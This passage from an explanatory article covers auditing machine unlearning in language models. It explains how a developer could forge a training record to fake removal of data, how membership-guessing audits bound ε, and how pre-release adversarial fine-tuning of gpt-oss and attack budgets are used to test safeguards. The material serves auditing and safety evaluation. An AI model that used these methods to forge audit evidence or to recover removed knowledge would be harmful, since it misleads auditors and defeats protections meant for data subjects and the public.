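Each training step moves the weights by the average of the changes that its examples would cause individually. Two examples that would change a weight by 2 and 6 move it by 4, and so do two others that would change it by 3 and 5. A dishonest developer can therefore replace every batch in the training record that contains the biography with one that has nearly the same effect, and arrive at the same weights up to rounding error. The new record shows a plausible way to train the model without the biography, although the developer has not changed the file. Thudi and colleagues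 did this with standard models and datasets.

They conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, not of the weights it produces. The same is true of ε, which describes how likely the procedure was to produce different files. You can't determine ε from one file, just as you can't tell from one toss whether a coin is fair.

An auditor therefore has to check which data went into the procedure, whether the developer ran the program as described, and whether the noise was random. Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, in which the computer produces a proof that it ran a particular program correctly. The noise also has to stay secret. If a developer publishes the random seed along with the code and weights, as open research projects sometimes do, others can recalculate the noise and remove its protection.

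*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also describes guarantees based on a retrained reference model as generally impossible to audit, and proposes a statistical test of the model's outputs instead. That test may be enough for a hosted model, but not for one with open weights.

Auditors who can run the procedure can at least detect false claims. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, repeatedly trained models on a dataset plus a random half of some extra batches, then made each model unlearn those batches. An auditor saw only the unlearned model and had to guess which batches had been in the training data. If removal works, the auditor should do little better than chance. The number of correct guesses gives a lower bound on ε.

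The limits were very small for the methods that have proofs, including noisy fine-tuning, but often exceeded 50 or 60 for common methods without proofs, such as gradient ascent and fine-tuning on the retain set. These values refer to whole groups of batches, so they are not comparable with VaultGemma's ε of 2 for one sequence. Even so, a guarantee with an ε of 50 would be worthless, because e^50 has 22 digits.

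The audit can show that a claim is false, but a low result doesn't prove that the claim is true, because a better auditor might guess correctly more often. The audit also requires many rounds of training and unlearning. Sarmasarkar and colleagues used small images and text by Shakespeare, but nobody could afford to train a large language model that many times.

### Testing before release

For most large models, then, all the developer can do is attack the model before publishing it and report the results. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss to measure dangerous skills rather than to check a deletion, but the method would be similar. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, OpenAI trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained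 it on security puzzles in which it could write and run code.

The resulting models did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below the company's high-risk level. They were perhaps slightly better at biology than other open-weight models of the time. These results contributed to the decision to publish gpt-oss.

This test is more demanding than asking the released model dangerous questions, because the testers had the skills and computing power of a leading AI company and were trying to make the model more dangerous. Its conclusion still depends on their methods and on the comparison with other models in August 2025. The released weights have not changed since then, but fine-tuning methods have continued to improve.

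Few developers publish such tests. Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that gpt-oss was, to their knowledge, the only leading open-weight model with published results from hostile fine-tuning before release. They list several unsolved problems:

- There is no standard set of attacks, and most studies try only fine-tuning.
- Testing every combination of settings, such as the learning rate, would cost too much.
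- Researchers measure the effort behind an attack in different units, including steps, tokens, computing power and working time.
- People have published many thousands of modified models, far more than anyone can test individually.

Papers that introduce a defence often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But other researchers who attacked the same kinds of defence found them much weaker, with the best lasting only a few hundred steps.

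### Stating the attack budget

A claim that a model "resists fine-tuning" is too vague to check. Even "resists 1,000 steps of fine-tuning" can mean a million tokens or 500 million, depending on how much text each step uses. A useful claim about the novelist's biography might read as follows, with invented numbers:

The developer removed 40 documents about the novelist. Outside testers had the weights but no earlier version of the model and none of the 40 documents. They fine-tuned the model on up to 50 million tokens about other writers, at six learning rates, both with LoRA and by changing all the weights. They also tried 4-bit and 8-bit quantization and pruning. The whole test used 2,000 hours on one graphics processor. The most successful attack recovered 5 of 300 removed facts in free-form answers, compared with 4 when used on a model trained without the documents.

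The attack budget includes the attacker's access, data and computing power, and it counts failed attempts as part of the effort. It also shows what the testers left out, so the claim does not apply to someone who has half of the documents or an older copy of the model.

The number of facts tested matters as well. Suppose the testers had chosen 300 facts at random from a set of 100,000 and recovered none. The same attack might still recover as much as 1% of the set, or 1,000 facts, because an attack with that success rate would find nothing in 300 attempts about one time in 20. A developer who has promised many people that their data are gone therefore needs a much larger test than one who has removed a single novel.
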